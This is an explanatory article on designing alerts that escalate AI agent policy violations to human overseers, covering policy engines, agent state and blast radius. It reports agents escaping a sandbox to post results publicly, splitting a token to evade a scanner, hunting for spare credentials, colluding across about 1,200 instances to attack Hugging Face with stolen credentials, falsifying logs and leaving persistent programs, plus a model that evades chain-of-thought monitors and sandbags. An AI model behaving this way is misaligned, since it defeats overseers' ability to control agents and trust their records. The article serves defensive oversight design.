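# Escalating AI Agent Policy Violations to People: What an Alert Should Contain

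## What counts as a violation, an alert and an escalation

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by using software tools, often over many steps. An agent preparing a quarterly report may read customer records, query a financial database, fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result. In discussing how to control agents, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses this example to illustrate that a language model picks each step as the work proceeds, so the same agent can do the same task differently on different days. Organisations that run agents therefore write policies, which are rules on what an agent may do, in a form that software or a reviewing model can apply.

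When an agent attempts something that a policy forbids, the system around it can block the action, record it, or tell a person. Escalation means passing the matter to an overseer, a person with the authority to decide on it. An alert is the message that tells the overseer about the violation. A message to somebody who can neither stop the agent nor overrule the policy may be useful, but it is not an escalation.

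### How a tool call reaches a decision

Agents act through tool calls. A tool call is one request to a tool, with its arguments, such as a request to run a specific query, send certain text to an address, or upload a particular file. The policy engine sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the policies. It has to be outside the agent because an instruction in the agent's prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but can't block it if the model proposes it anyway, and an agent that can write code could in principle bypass checks inside its own program.

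*Sapien* (2026) describes one such engine. When a user's request arrives, the engine generates a policy for that task. Before each tool call, it checks the tool and the arguments against the policy. After an allowed call returns, it updates its state with the result, so the next check reflects what has already happened.

Policies can be simple. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rule language that Amazon's cloud division developed, permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore keeps these rules outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

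*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, treats the policy engine's decision as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the active policy. The decision can be allow, deny or prompt, which puts the question to a person. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software vendor Coralogix, gives examples in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. A read-only query on a live database might run automatically, a write might need approval, and the engine can block a destructive command outright. The engine can also allow a call and record it. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* documents a log-only mode in which the engine records whether it would have allowed or denied each call but enforces nothing. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting every new policy this way.

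Many violations are invisible in any single call. Reading a database is routine and so is sending an email, but an email to an outsider after a read of confidential records may be a leak. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an engine that can deny such a combination even where the agent has permission for each half of it. Kaptein and colleagues put the idea into mathematics. Each policy $j$ takes in the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes next and facts that the engine tracks across all the organisation's agents, and returns a probability $\pi_j$ that going ahead would break that policy. The engine then computes

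$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j),$$

which is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, if the policies fail independently of each other. One of their example policies scores any outbound transfer by the most sensitive data the task has touched so far. If an agent has read data at level 4 on a 5-point scale, sending a file outside the company scores 0.8. Had it read nothing sensitive, the same transfer would score 0. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and its authors concede that in the implementation they describe, the scores rank how serious a concern is and do not yet track how often real violations occur.

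An engine can only check the calls that pass through it. AWS states this limit for its own gateway, which blocks everything by default but governs only the traffic that a company routes through it. A company that rents an agent may get only logs after the fact, in which case its engine can raise an alert but cannot prevent the violation.

### Four tests of the definition

A violation is an action, attempted or completed, that a policy forbids.

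An attempt that the engine blocks still counts as a violation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which covers the automatic reviewer in the company's coding agent, describes an agent that ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. The reviewer is meant to block such searches. Blocking one prevents the harm, and the organisation also learns that the agent can reach spare credentials and will look for them. Assaraf told Help Net Security that a block should leave a complete record of what the agent attempted and why the engine stopped it.

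A completed act clearly counts as a violation, and some of its effects may be impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network) and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

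An act that follows the letter of a policy but defeats its purpose is harder to classify. In another episode from OpenAI, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token in its first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the token never appeared in one piece. If the policy is "no text that looks like a token", the second attempt complied. But the scanner was only a means of applying a policy, which was presumably that the model should not use that credential there. On that reading, the second attempt is a violation, and a worse one than the first, because the model wrote that it was working around the scanner.

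This reading requires judging purpose, which string matching cannot do. Anthropic uses a reviewing model that is instructed to evaluate a command's real effect rather than its surface text. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates what the script does. Where a policy has no stated purpose and its text permits the act, the organisation has probably found a gap in its rules rather than a violation, but a person may need to know about it just as urgently.

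A harmless act that a badly written policy forbids is still a violation by the definition, but the policy needs fixing. Assaraf gives the example of a rule that requires human approval for every action touching a live system, which prevents an agent from doing basic diagnosis during an outage. Several sensible policies can also combine to forbid a harmless act. Under the formula above, ten policy scores of 0.05 for the same action combine to 0.40. If the engine mistakenly stops a harmless act that no policy forbids, there is no violation. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, its reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

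The word "violation" covers many events too minor to interrupt anyone for. Which ones should reach a person depends on severity, the rank an organisation gives each violation.

### Why blocking is not enough

If the engine has stopped the action, there is often no need to alert a person. In Anthropic's design, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path, and the agent usually finds one.

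But the agent may also try another route to the same forbidden result, and feedback can help it find one. *Sapien* returns the argument that failed, the test it failed and the test's source code, which would be as useful to an agent trying to get past the test as to one trying to comply. As a backstop, Anthropic's system counts denials. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the model and turns to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. This catches an agent that keeps failing but would miss one whose second route works, because that session contains a single denial followed by what looks like a normal call.

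In March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues still thought it reasonable to assume that agents would not plan their way around the engine, though they called the assumption fragile. The split-token episode, which OpenAI made public four months later, is a counterexample. It is a single episode from the company's own account, with no figure for how often such things happen. Even so, an organisation deciding whether to rely on blocks alone can't assume that its agents won't plan around them.

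A block also doesn't show why the agent acted. Anthropic lists four causes of a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, solving the user's problem by means the user would not accept. It may have made an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Somebody may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not see this in practice at the time of writing.

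Anthropic blocks the call in all four cases, which is right for that single call, but the cases need very different follow-up. A mistake may need only a corrected label, while a planted instruction stays in the file, where the next agent will read it. The engine may be unable to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but deliberately not the files and pages the agent has read, so that planted instructions can't sway the reviewer too. If a planted instruction in a file leads the agent to try to send passwords to some address, the reviewer can block the transfer without ever seeing the file, so a person has to check what the agent read.

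### Approval requests, alerts and incident reports

People who run agents receive several kinds of messages about them, which are easy to confuse. The messages differ in when they arrive, who receives them and, most importantly, what the recipient can still change.

| Message | When it goes out | Who receives it | What the recipient can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request | Before a permitted but sensitive action runs | The user or a designated approver | The whole action, which has not happened yet |
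| Alert | When the policy engine or a monitor finds a violation | The overseer | Whether a held call runs, whether the agent continues and what access it keeps |
| Incident report | After the event | Parties outside the organisation | Only their own protection and response |

An approval request doesn't imply that the agent did anything wrong. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the code an agent has just written, pauses if it finds a sensitive tool such as a database write, and resumes once somebody approves. In *CHEQ*, a draft that has since expired, Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed a standard way for people to confirm actions that agents suggest.

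Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, contrasts that kind of confirmation with escalation. The agent chooses to ask under CHEQ, whereas under HEM the controlling component enforces a pause that the agent cannot opt out of. A policy can send an action to a person instead of permitting or denying it. The session is then pending, and the agent cannot make any change under the system's control until a valid decision arrives or the time runs out. HEM is also a draft, written by a single author, and no standards body has adopted it.

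The distinction between asking for approval and sending an alert is not always clear in practice. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a table of example policies in which the engine blocks any read of a credential file, but the rule for sensitive files in its sample code requires human approval instead. Either choice could be sensible, but the person receives a different message in each case. An approval request asks for a yes or no about one call, while an alert has to cover what went wrong, including anything that happened before that call.

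OpenAI's post on its long-running model is an incident report. The company published it voluntarily, though the law requires some incident reports. The post appeared several weeks after OpenAI had fixed the safeguards and restored limited access, so readers could learn from the events but not influence them.

### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company's agent reconciles supplier invoices. When an import fails one night, the agent tries to upload the whole supplier table, 12,400 records with bank details, to an outside file-conversion service. The policy engine holds the upload.

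Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar incident. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the company's own agent tried to publish the same report to a public code-sharing site. The reviewer denied the call and asked the user what to do next.

The invented company's agent had also sent out a 200-record sample earlier, through a tool that the policy did not cover. No engine blocked that call, so there is no denial to count.

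The overseer who gets the alert needs to know what the agent attempted, which policy the attempt broke, what state the agent is in, and how far the harm reaches. "Upload held" doesn't adequately describe the attempt without the contents and the destination. The overseer also needs to see the rule to tell a serious leak from a badly written policy. The agent's state matters because holding one call does not necessarily stop an agent, and this one may be waiting for a reply or already trying something else with the same credentials. An alert based only on the held call would list zero records outside the company, when the true number is 200 and can still rise if the agent keeps its access to the uncovered tool.

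## The attempted action, the violated policy and the agent's state

An overseer can't tell from the one-line alert "agent tried to export data" whether there is a problem. The same alert would appear if an agent saved last month's totals to the finance team's own drive or if the invoice agent sent 12,400 supplier records with bank details to an outside service. The overseer would have to search the logs to find out which had happened.

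### The attempted action

The alert should contain the tool call: the tool and its version, the exact arguments, the target, the time, and the call's outcome. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers record every action an agent took or attempted through a tool, and whatever the tool returned. Their recommendation is for investigations after something has gone wrong, but an overseer reviewing a held call needs the same material for a smaller investigation, with less time to do it.

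An alert should show exactly what the agent tried to do without exposing sensitive data. If the agent runs a script, the arguments may be no more than a file name. The alert then needs the script's contents at the moment of the call, since the agent may have changed the file afterwards. But an alert that reproduces everything the agent tried to send would put thousands of bank details in somebody's inbox. Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, has a system that reviews records of its agents' work, removing access keys and user identities but keeping the patterns that matter for judging safety. For the invoice upload, the alert can give the table's name, its columns, the row count and the destination, which are enough for the overseer to decide, and link to the full call for people allowed to open it.

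The alert should also name the target's owner. In a test that OpenAI described in July 2026, a model detected that a computing resource had disappeared. It began logging in to other machines under the same user's name, then tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. The commands for both would look much alike, so an overseer who can't see who owns each machine can't tell a clumsy search from an attempt to enter a colleague's computer.

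Another problem with paraphrases is that the agent may have written them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its study of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, and gave the change an innocuous description. An AI system that METR used to read the records wrote up the episode without making clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. An overseer who saw only that write-up would have had much less reason to worry than one who saw the change.

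The alert should record when the call was attempted, not when the alert was sent, so that the overseer can match the call with other systems' logs.

The overseer's next step depends on what happened to the call. In a separate case, the OpenAI model that had searched through other machines got stuck behind unresponsive processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out and never ran. In a trial at Snowflake, an agent's similar command succeeded and ended a process for every user of a cloud workspace. Both companies had an agent to correct, but Snowflake also had to deal with other people's interrupted work.

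If the engine blocked the call, the overseer can usually take some time to respond. A held call needs an answer because the agent is waiting. A completed call may need to be undone, and if a call was partly completed, the alert has to show how far it got, such as 3,000 of the 12,400 records. "Unknown" is also a useful status, because a service may have carried out a request even if the call timed out before an answer came back. If the alert lists that call as failed, the overseer probably won't check whether the request went through.

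### The violated policy

To decide whether to uphold the rule or overrule it, the overseer needs this part of the alert to give the rule's identifier and version, its text, the reason for it, and the condition that matched. With only an identifier, the overseer can trust the engine or ignore it, but can't judge whether it was right. Suppose the invoice agent broke a rule against sending supplier bank details to destinations outside an approved list, but the company signed a contract with the conversion service yesterday and nobody updated the list. An overseer who can see the rule and the condition will spot the mistake quickly.

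Exceptions are easy to get wrong when turning a policy into code. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested a prototype policy engine on published rules for cloud software, comparing its decisions with the verdicts that came with the rules. An early version agreed in 37 of 42 cases. All five disagreements involved exemptions that his version of the rules couldn't express, and after he fixed this, the engine agreed in all 42.

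Chernov also tested how much an auditor could learn from a record alone. He wrote six questions and compared the ordinary log of a checker that admits or rejects a single request with a fuller record of the options considered and the reasons for rejecting each. An auditor could answer two of the questions from the ordinary log (whether the checker admitted the request and, if not, why) and all six from the fuller record. The test covered only ten decisions, and it favored the fuller record because Chernov chose the questions, three of which make sense only for a system choosing among several options.

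The sixth question, whether somebody can work out the decision again from the record and check it, matters more for alerts. If a rule depends only on the call, the call and the rule's text are enough. But if a rule forbids outside transfers after the agent has read confidential data, nobody can check the decision unless the alert also lists the reads that the engine had information about. Chernov's prototype doesn't yet record this kind of context.

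The version matters most just after somebody has edited a rule. If forty alerts arrive the next morning, the likely culprit is the edit.

An alert should also list every rule that matched or that limits the alternatives, because rules can conflict. In Chernov's invented example, a dataset is both European personal data and sensitive financial data. One rule requires European personal data to stay in European data centres. Another requires a specially trusted service for sensitive financial data, and the only such service runs in the United States. No agent can do the task while following both rules. An overseer who saw only the European rule might think the agent had been careless and tell it to use a European service, which would break the other rule.

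Finally, the overseer needs to know whether a fixed rule or a model's judgement matched the action to the policy. Some systems, such as Claude Code, already separate the two. Claude Code applies its fixed rules for denying a call or asking the user before its reviewing model looks at anything. According to Anthropic, the model first gives a quick yes or no on every remaining call, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. The quick stage produces no explanation, so an alert based on it alone could not tell an overseer why the call was flagged. Snowflake's system also has two stages, and both return a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score, which is closer to what an alert needs.

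When a fixed rule matches, the facts are usually clear, such as that the destination wasn't on the allowed list. The overseer has to decide whether the rule should apply in this case, and can often do that from the alert. There are exceptions, such as a rule that relies on a wrong label, but the overseer can check the label.

When a model flags something, the overseer first has to find out whether anything forbidden happened. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewing model may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the environment, and may sometimes block harmless ones. Snowflake tried its system on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack the company's own systems to test them. At first it found potentially risky activity for every tester, but once it took into account what each one had permission to do, it issued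 no alerts. In a separate trial on about 12,000 records of ordinary engineering work, it flagged three people. One case was the agent that ended the shared process. The other two alerts were wrong, because they flagged ordinary software development that resembled scanning a network. Three people are too few to give an error rate, and Snowflake ran the trial itself.

A model's suspicion is a good reason to pause an agent while someone investigates, since a pause is usually easy to undo, but it is not a good reason to accuse the user. A confidence score helps only if the organisation has compared earlier scores with what investigations found. If most alerts scored 0.9 turn out to be false, the overseer should know that before treating 0.9 as near certainty.

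### The agent's state

An agent could attempt the same action and violate the same policy because it misread its task, followed an instruction planted in a file, did what a dishonest user wanted, or went too far on its own. The agent's state lets the overseer tell these causes apart.

Snowflake uses paired examples to distinguish an agent's overreach from a user's misuse. In one pair, the first example is an agent that goes beyond its approved diagnostics while investigating an outage and tries to exploit another system. In the second, a user directs the agent to break into someone else's system and splits the work into requests that each look harmless. The table applies the four explanations to the invoice agent's held upload.

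| What happened | What the agent's state would show | What the overseer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The task was to "convert the failed file and import it again", and the agent took this to include outside services | Reword the task, refuse the upload and let the agent continue |
| Injected instruction | The service's address first appears in a supplier's invoice that the agent opened a few steps earlier | Stop the agent, isolate the invoice and find out which other agents have read it |
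| User's misuse | The user supplied the address, perhaps in pieces, and has no job that calls for it | Suspend the user's access and review the user's other sessions |
| Agent's overreach | Nobody asked for outside conversion, nothing the agent had read suggested it, and the engine had already denied two other routes | Stop the agent and withdraw credentials that the task doesn't need |

Where the address first appeared matters a lot, so the recent steps in the alert have to go back at least that far. An alert that always shows only the last five steps would leave out an invoice the agent opened six steps back.

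More than one row can apply to the same incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training and design), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking a crucial input). They note that a single prompt injection can involve both the malicious page and a developer's failure to filter what the agent reads. Different people can fix these problems, so if an alert lists only the first plausible cause, the other may remain.

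Some cases fit none of the rows well. When OpenAI's model posted its results on GitHub, it was following the benchmark's genuine instructions over the user's. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, though it doesn't say that this explains the posting. This memory problem is a good reason for the alert to quote the original task word for word and state how long ago the agent received it.

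The person or agent that gave the task can be hard to identify. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, warns that systems often log a call an agent makes for a user as if the user had made it. If the invoice agent runs under an accountant's login, the log may show the accountant uploading supplier bank details at 2 a.m. South recommends credentials with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that the log shows who gave permission and which agent acted. If the agent hands work to other agents, the overseer needs to see the whole chain of delegation back to a person.

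The exact model and version help the overseer see whether other agents have the same problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend including them in incident reports so that investigators can group incidents by system and try to reproduce them. They mention an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause this. An organisation that sees the same violation from many agents just after an update should suspect the update before blaming the users.

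The alert should list the credentials the agent holds now and cover what they allow it to do under the blast radius. South notes that long tasks can outlast an access token and need some way to renew it, so the agent may keep its access past the listed expiry time. An agent can also gain a new skill or connection partway through a job, so a description of its setup from a few hours earlier may be wrong.

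The alert should list each earlier denial with its target and reason. A count of three denials could mean that the agent made the same typing error three times or that it tried three routes to the same forbidden file. OpenAI's monitor reviews the whole run for this reason. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

The alert also has to show whether the agent is running, held or stopped, and whether it has left anything behind. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had set up small programs that sent information to other agents after the agent that built them had finished. An overseer who reads only "stopped" would miss these programs, so the alert should also list any background processes and scheduled jobs that the agent started.

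All this is too much to fit in one message. The records of single agent runs that METR worked with were often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The alert can include a selection and link to the rest, as long as the rest has not been deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping full logs for an initial period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. It would be sensible for sending an alert to suspend deletion automatically.

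### Who should write the record

The policy engine should write the fields for the action and the policy, and the system that issues credentials should supply the identities. The agent would be the easiest source for most of these fields, since it has the details of its task and can explain its last step, but it is also suspected of the violation. The alert can include the agent's explanation in a field labelled as the agent's own account.

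Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* covers a product that compares the two kinds of record. Sysdig, a security vendor, claims that for every action an agent writes in its own log, the kernel records about seven processes carrying it out. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which starts and tracks every program. The figure comes from early use of Sysdig's own product, with no sample size or method given. It suggests that an agent's log is a coarse summary of what happened on the machine, but not that agents hide six actions out of seven, because a single ordinary command can start several helper processes.

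A kernel record can show that a program opened a connection to the conversion service, but not why, and Sysdig itself says that security teams need both the kernel record and the agent's log. The two are probably most useful when compared. If they show different commands, someone should investigate, even if the policies allow both.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is evidence, but somebody has to check it against what the agent did. Some agents have been remarkably frank in it. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. METR's investigators relied heavily on such passages. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that an agent's account of what it did is useful context but isn't evidence,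 which seems too strong.

An agent's admission deserves more weight than its excuse. If the invoice agent wrote that it knew the upload was forbidden, it is much less likely to have misread an instruction. If it wrote that it believed the service was approved, that could be true, but the overseer should look for the message or file that led it to believe so. Ezell and colleagues note that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, and they cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide its bad behaviour.

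The absence of an admission in an agent's chain of thought is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol overall to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

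Anthropic removes the agent's messages before a reviewing model judges a tool call, so the agent can't argue its case. A human overseer probably needs the agent's explanation, since it may point to a file worth checking. But the alert should put the explanation after the call, the rule and the independent record, so that it doesn't bias how the overseer reads the evidence.

A record kept outside the agent is independent only if the agent can't reach the system that produces it. The records METR studied came from OpenAI's systems, yet in at least 96 of them, about 7% of those it examined, agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. Every instance METR found was a small and obvious test that the agent had to take visible steps to set up. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, not people. But an overseer relying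 on those records would still have been misled about what ran.

Chernov recommends append-only storage that makes any later change detectable. This protects a true entry from an agent that tries to rewrite it, but it would also preserve a false entry. Catching a false entry requires another record from a source the agent can't access, such as the network gateway or the service that received the request.

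### One agent among 1,200

An accurate description of one agent can leave out the main cause of what it did. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of an oversight in the benchmark, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents came to use a shared store of software packages as a message board, where METR counted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

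An alert about one of these agents would have correctly given its task as exploiting a certain program and the task's source as OpenAI's test system, but by then the agent might have been working on another agent's request. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of the 30 agents whose records METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some of the agents' actions would also look senseless in isolation. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board, so the record of an agent that used them later wouldn't show where they came from.

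Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating this. They reassembled 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files, into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could follow a request from one agent to the next by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

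The agents' records included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To find out how much was missing from their data, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the data included a bit over 90% of what those agents did there.

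The main collection of messages didn't cover every channel the agents used to communicate. Many records had small gaps, often because the agent's working environment had reset. Between July 13 and 19, agents gained administrator access to systems that ran the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out. It also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on July 12. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR couldn't exclude a small contribution from other models.

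The investigators couldn't read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing credits they used, worth about $400,000, for free. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but doubted that it would have caught them. It also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it depended on the company for the data. METR's overall account is still convincing because it rests on thousands of messages that the investigators could match with the agents' own records. Its anecdotes about single agents deserve more caution, as METR says.

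An overseer can't do this kind of work in the middle of the night, so the records have to show the links between agents from the start, with a sender on every message and a log of who reads from and writes to each shared store. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had suggested that investigators might need to combine logs when one agent continues another's work. In this case, the agent that founded the message board handed over to a successor with the same task. An alert can include such links without reconstructing a whole conspiracy. For the invoice agent, it might be enough to note that another agent had sent files to the same conversion service an hour earlier, and that both had read the same supplier's invoice.

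## Blast radius, or how far the harm could reach

Even when an alert accurately describes the attempt, the rule and the agent, the overseer may not know how much damage the attempt could cause. Engineers call this the blast radius.

In reliability engineering, Kang (2025), an architect at Amazon's cloud division, defines blast radius as the largest impact a system failure might have. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* is a chapter on chaos engineering, the practice of breaking parts of a live system on purpose to see how it copes. It describes experiments that should have affected a small percentage of users but set off cascading failures and affected more, so the engineers had to make an emergency stop. Engineers usually limit the blast radius by dividing the system into separate parts. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares this to the bulkheads in a ship, which confine the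 water from a breach to one section of the hull.

Security engineers use "blast radius" both for how far an attack could spread and for how far it actually spread. Google illustrates the first meaning in a chapter on designing resilient systems. If the Trojans had put the wooden horse in a closed courtyard, the soldiers inside would have had no access to the rest of the city. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding the Blast Radius* uses the second meaning for the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders got into company networks through a software update, forged login tokens and moved on to Microsoft's cloud services. If an alert about an agent contains the line "blast radius: 12,400 records", the overseer can't tell whether those records have leaked or only could leak.

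### Three figures for one alert

An alert should give three separate figures. Realised harm is the harm the agent has already done. Attempted harm is the harm the forbidden action would have done if it had gone through. Reachable harm is the harm the agent could still do with the access it has now.

Suppose a single credential gives the invoice agent access to the supplier database, the payment system and the tool that sent the 200-record sample, and the payment system limits the agent to 50,000 euros a day.

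| Figure | In the invoice case | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | 200 records already outside the company | Notify the suppliers |
| Attempted harm | 12,400 records in the held upload | Refuse the call |
| Reachable harm | All 12,400 records, plus payments of up to 50,000 euros a day, while the credential stays valid | Revoke the credential |

These responses can't substitute for one another. Refusing the upload doesn't help the 200 suppliers whose bank details have already leaked, and it leaves the uncovered tool open. Revoking the credential closes that tool and the payment system, but the suppliers still need to be told about the leak, and telling them doesn't stop the agent.

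The figures also overlap, so adding them would count some suppliers twice. The sample came from the same table as the upload, so releasing the held call would expose 12,200 more suppliers, not 12,400.

The longer an agent keeps its access to payments, the more harm it could do. If the alert goes out on Friday evening and nobody revokes the credential until Monday morning, the agent could spend its daily limit four times, for a total of 200,000 euros, assuming the limit resets at midnight and the system pays out at weekends.

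### Estimating reachable harm

The overseer can identify realised and attempted harm from complete records of what the agent did, but has to work out reachable harm from the agent's access.

The estimate starts with a list of the agent's credentials, including any it has inherited. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that agents in companies usually run with the permissions of whoever created them, which worries practitioners. A governance professional in healthcare described how someone without access to patient records could see them by using an agent that a colleague with access had built. The agent's instructions don't remove anything from the list, according to Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses an incident in which one agent could reach both a database and its backups.

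The next step is to work out what each credential can read, change, delete, pay or publish. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that in cloud systems some permissions belong to the identity and others to the resource, with conditions on both, and that no single place stores the combined result. Someone who checks only one kind will get a wrong answer. A credential may also open a folder that contains another credential, so the estimate has to trace a graph of these links. The blast radius is everything the agent can reach by following them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes several methods of this kind.

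In the invoice case, the credential can read the supplier table, send files out and make payments. The 50,000-euro figure assumes that it can't edit the table. If it could, the agent could change a supplier's bank details, and the finance team's next payment run could send money to the wrong account. The daily limit wouldn't prevent this, because the agent wouldn't be making the payment.

The payment run shows why the estimate has to include the systems and agents that use the agent's output. These can lie outside the company. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* worried that a company's agent might deal with a third party's agent, which might have access to a fourth or fifth party that nobody had authorised.

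*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a way to limit reach when agents delegate work to each other. Every resource $r$ gets a fixed score, $\text{blast}(r)$, between 0 and 1, and every agent $p_i$ gets a scope and a budget. The most it can reach is

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) \cap \{r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i)\},$$

that is, the resources within its scope whose score fits into what remains of its budget. An agent with 0.5 left couldn't touch a payment system scored at 0.7. The paper proves that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it, which would make the estimate much easier because the first agent's reach would cover the whole chain. The proof applies only where the infrastructure enforces both limits. In the healthcare example, nothing did.

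The last step is to mark which of these harms somebody could undo, and how quickly.

### Measuring reach with a graph of tools

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested an estimate of this kind. They assume that an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads, and they ask how many dangerous tools the attacker can get to from one compromised tool. Their graph links tool A to tool B if A's output has the right type for an input that B requires, or if text from A's output turned up in B's input often enough in trial runs. The blast radius from an entry tool $e$ is then

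$$BR(e) = \frac{|\text{Reach}(e) \cap H|}{|H|},$$

where $H$ is the set of high-risk tools, meaning those that can leak data or have irreversible effects. The defender plans for the worst entry point.

PRISM reduces the blast radius by taking tools away in a sandbox and checking whether the agent can still do its task. In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. The assistant used a command terminal in 31% of runs but didn't need it, because when the terminal was removed, it read a copy of the logs elsewhere. After trimming, the only high-risk action available to an attacker was creating a bug report. Over three sets of simulated tasks, the average blast radius fell from 100% with every tool available to 15.9%, while the success rate barely changed, from 79.4% to 78.2%.

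For alerts, the graph's accuracy matters more. In 200 random cases, it included 93.8% of the tools an attacker could reach, plus an average of 0.7 tools the attacker couldn't. It missed something in seven cases, each time because the agent had passed along a credential in ordinary prose and the software didn't recognise it. This is a good result, but the environments were simulations, and according to the paper, real tools will probably return more varied data.

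The measure also counts tools rather than damage, so a tool that pays suppliers counts the same as one that posts comments if both are in the high-risk set. That is fine for deciding which tools to remove, but an overseer needs to know about the 12,400 records and the 50,000 euros.

### What somebody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. An R0 action changes nothing. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the previous state exactly. After an R2 action, a further action can make up for the change at a known, limited cost. Correcting an R3 action requires a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. An R4 action is irreversible.

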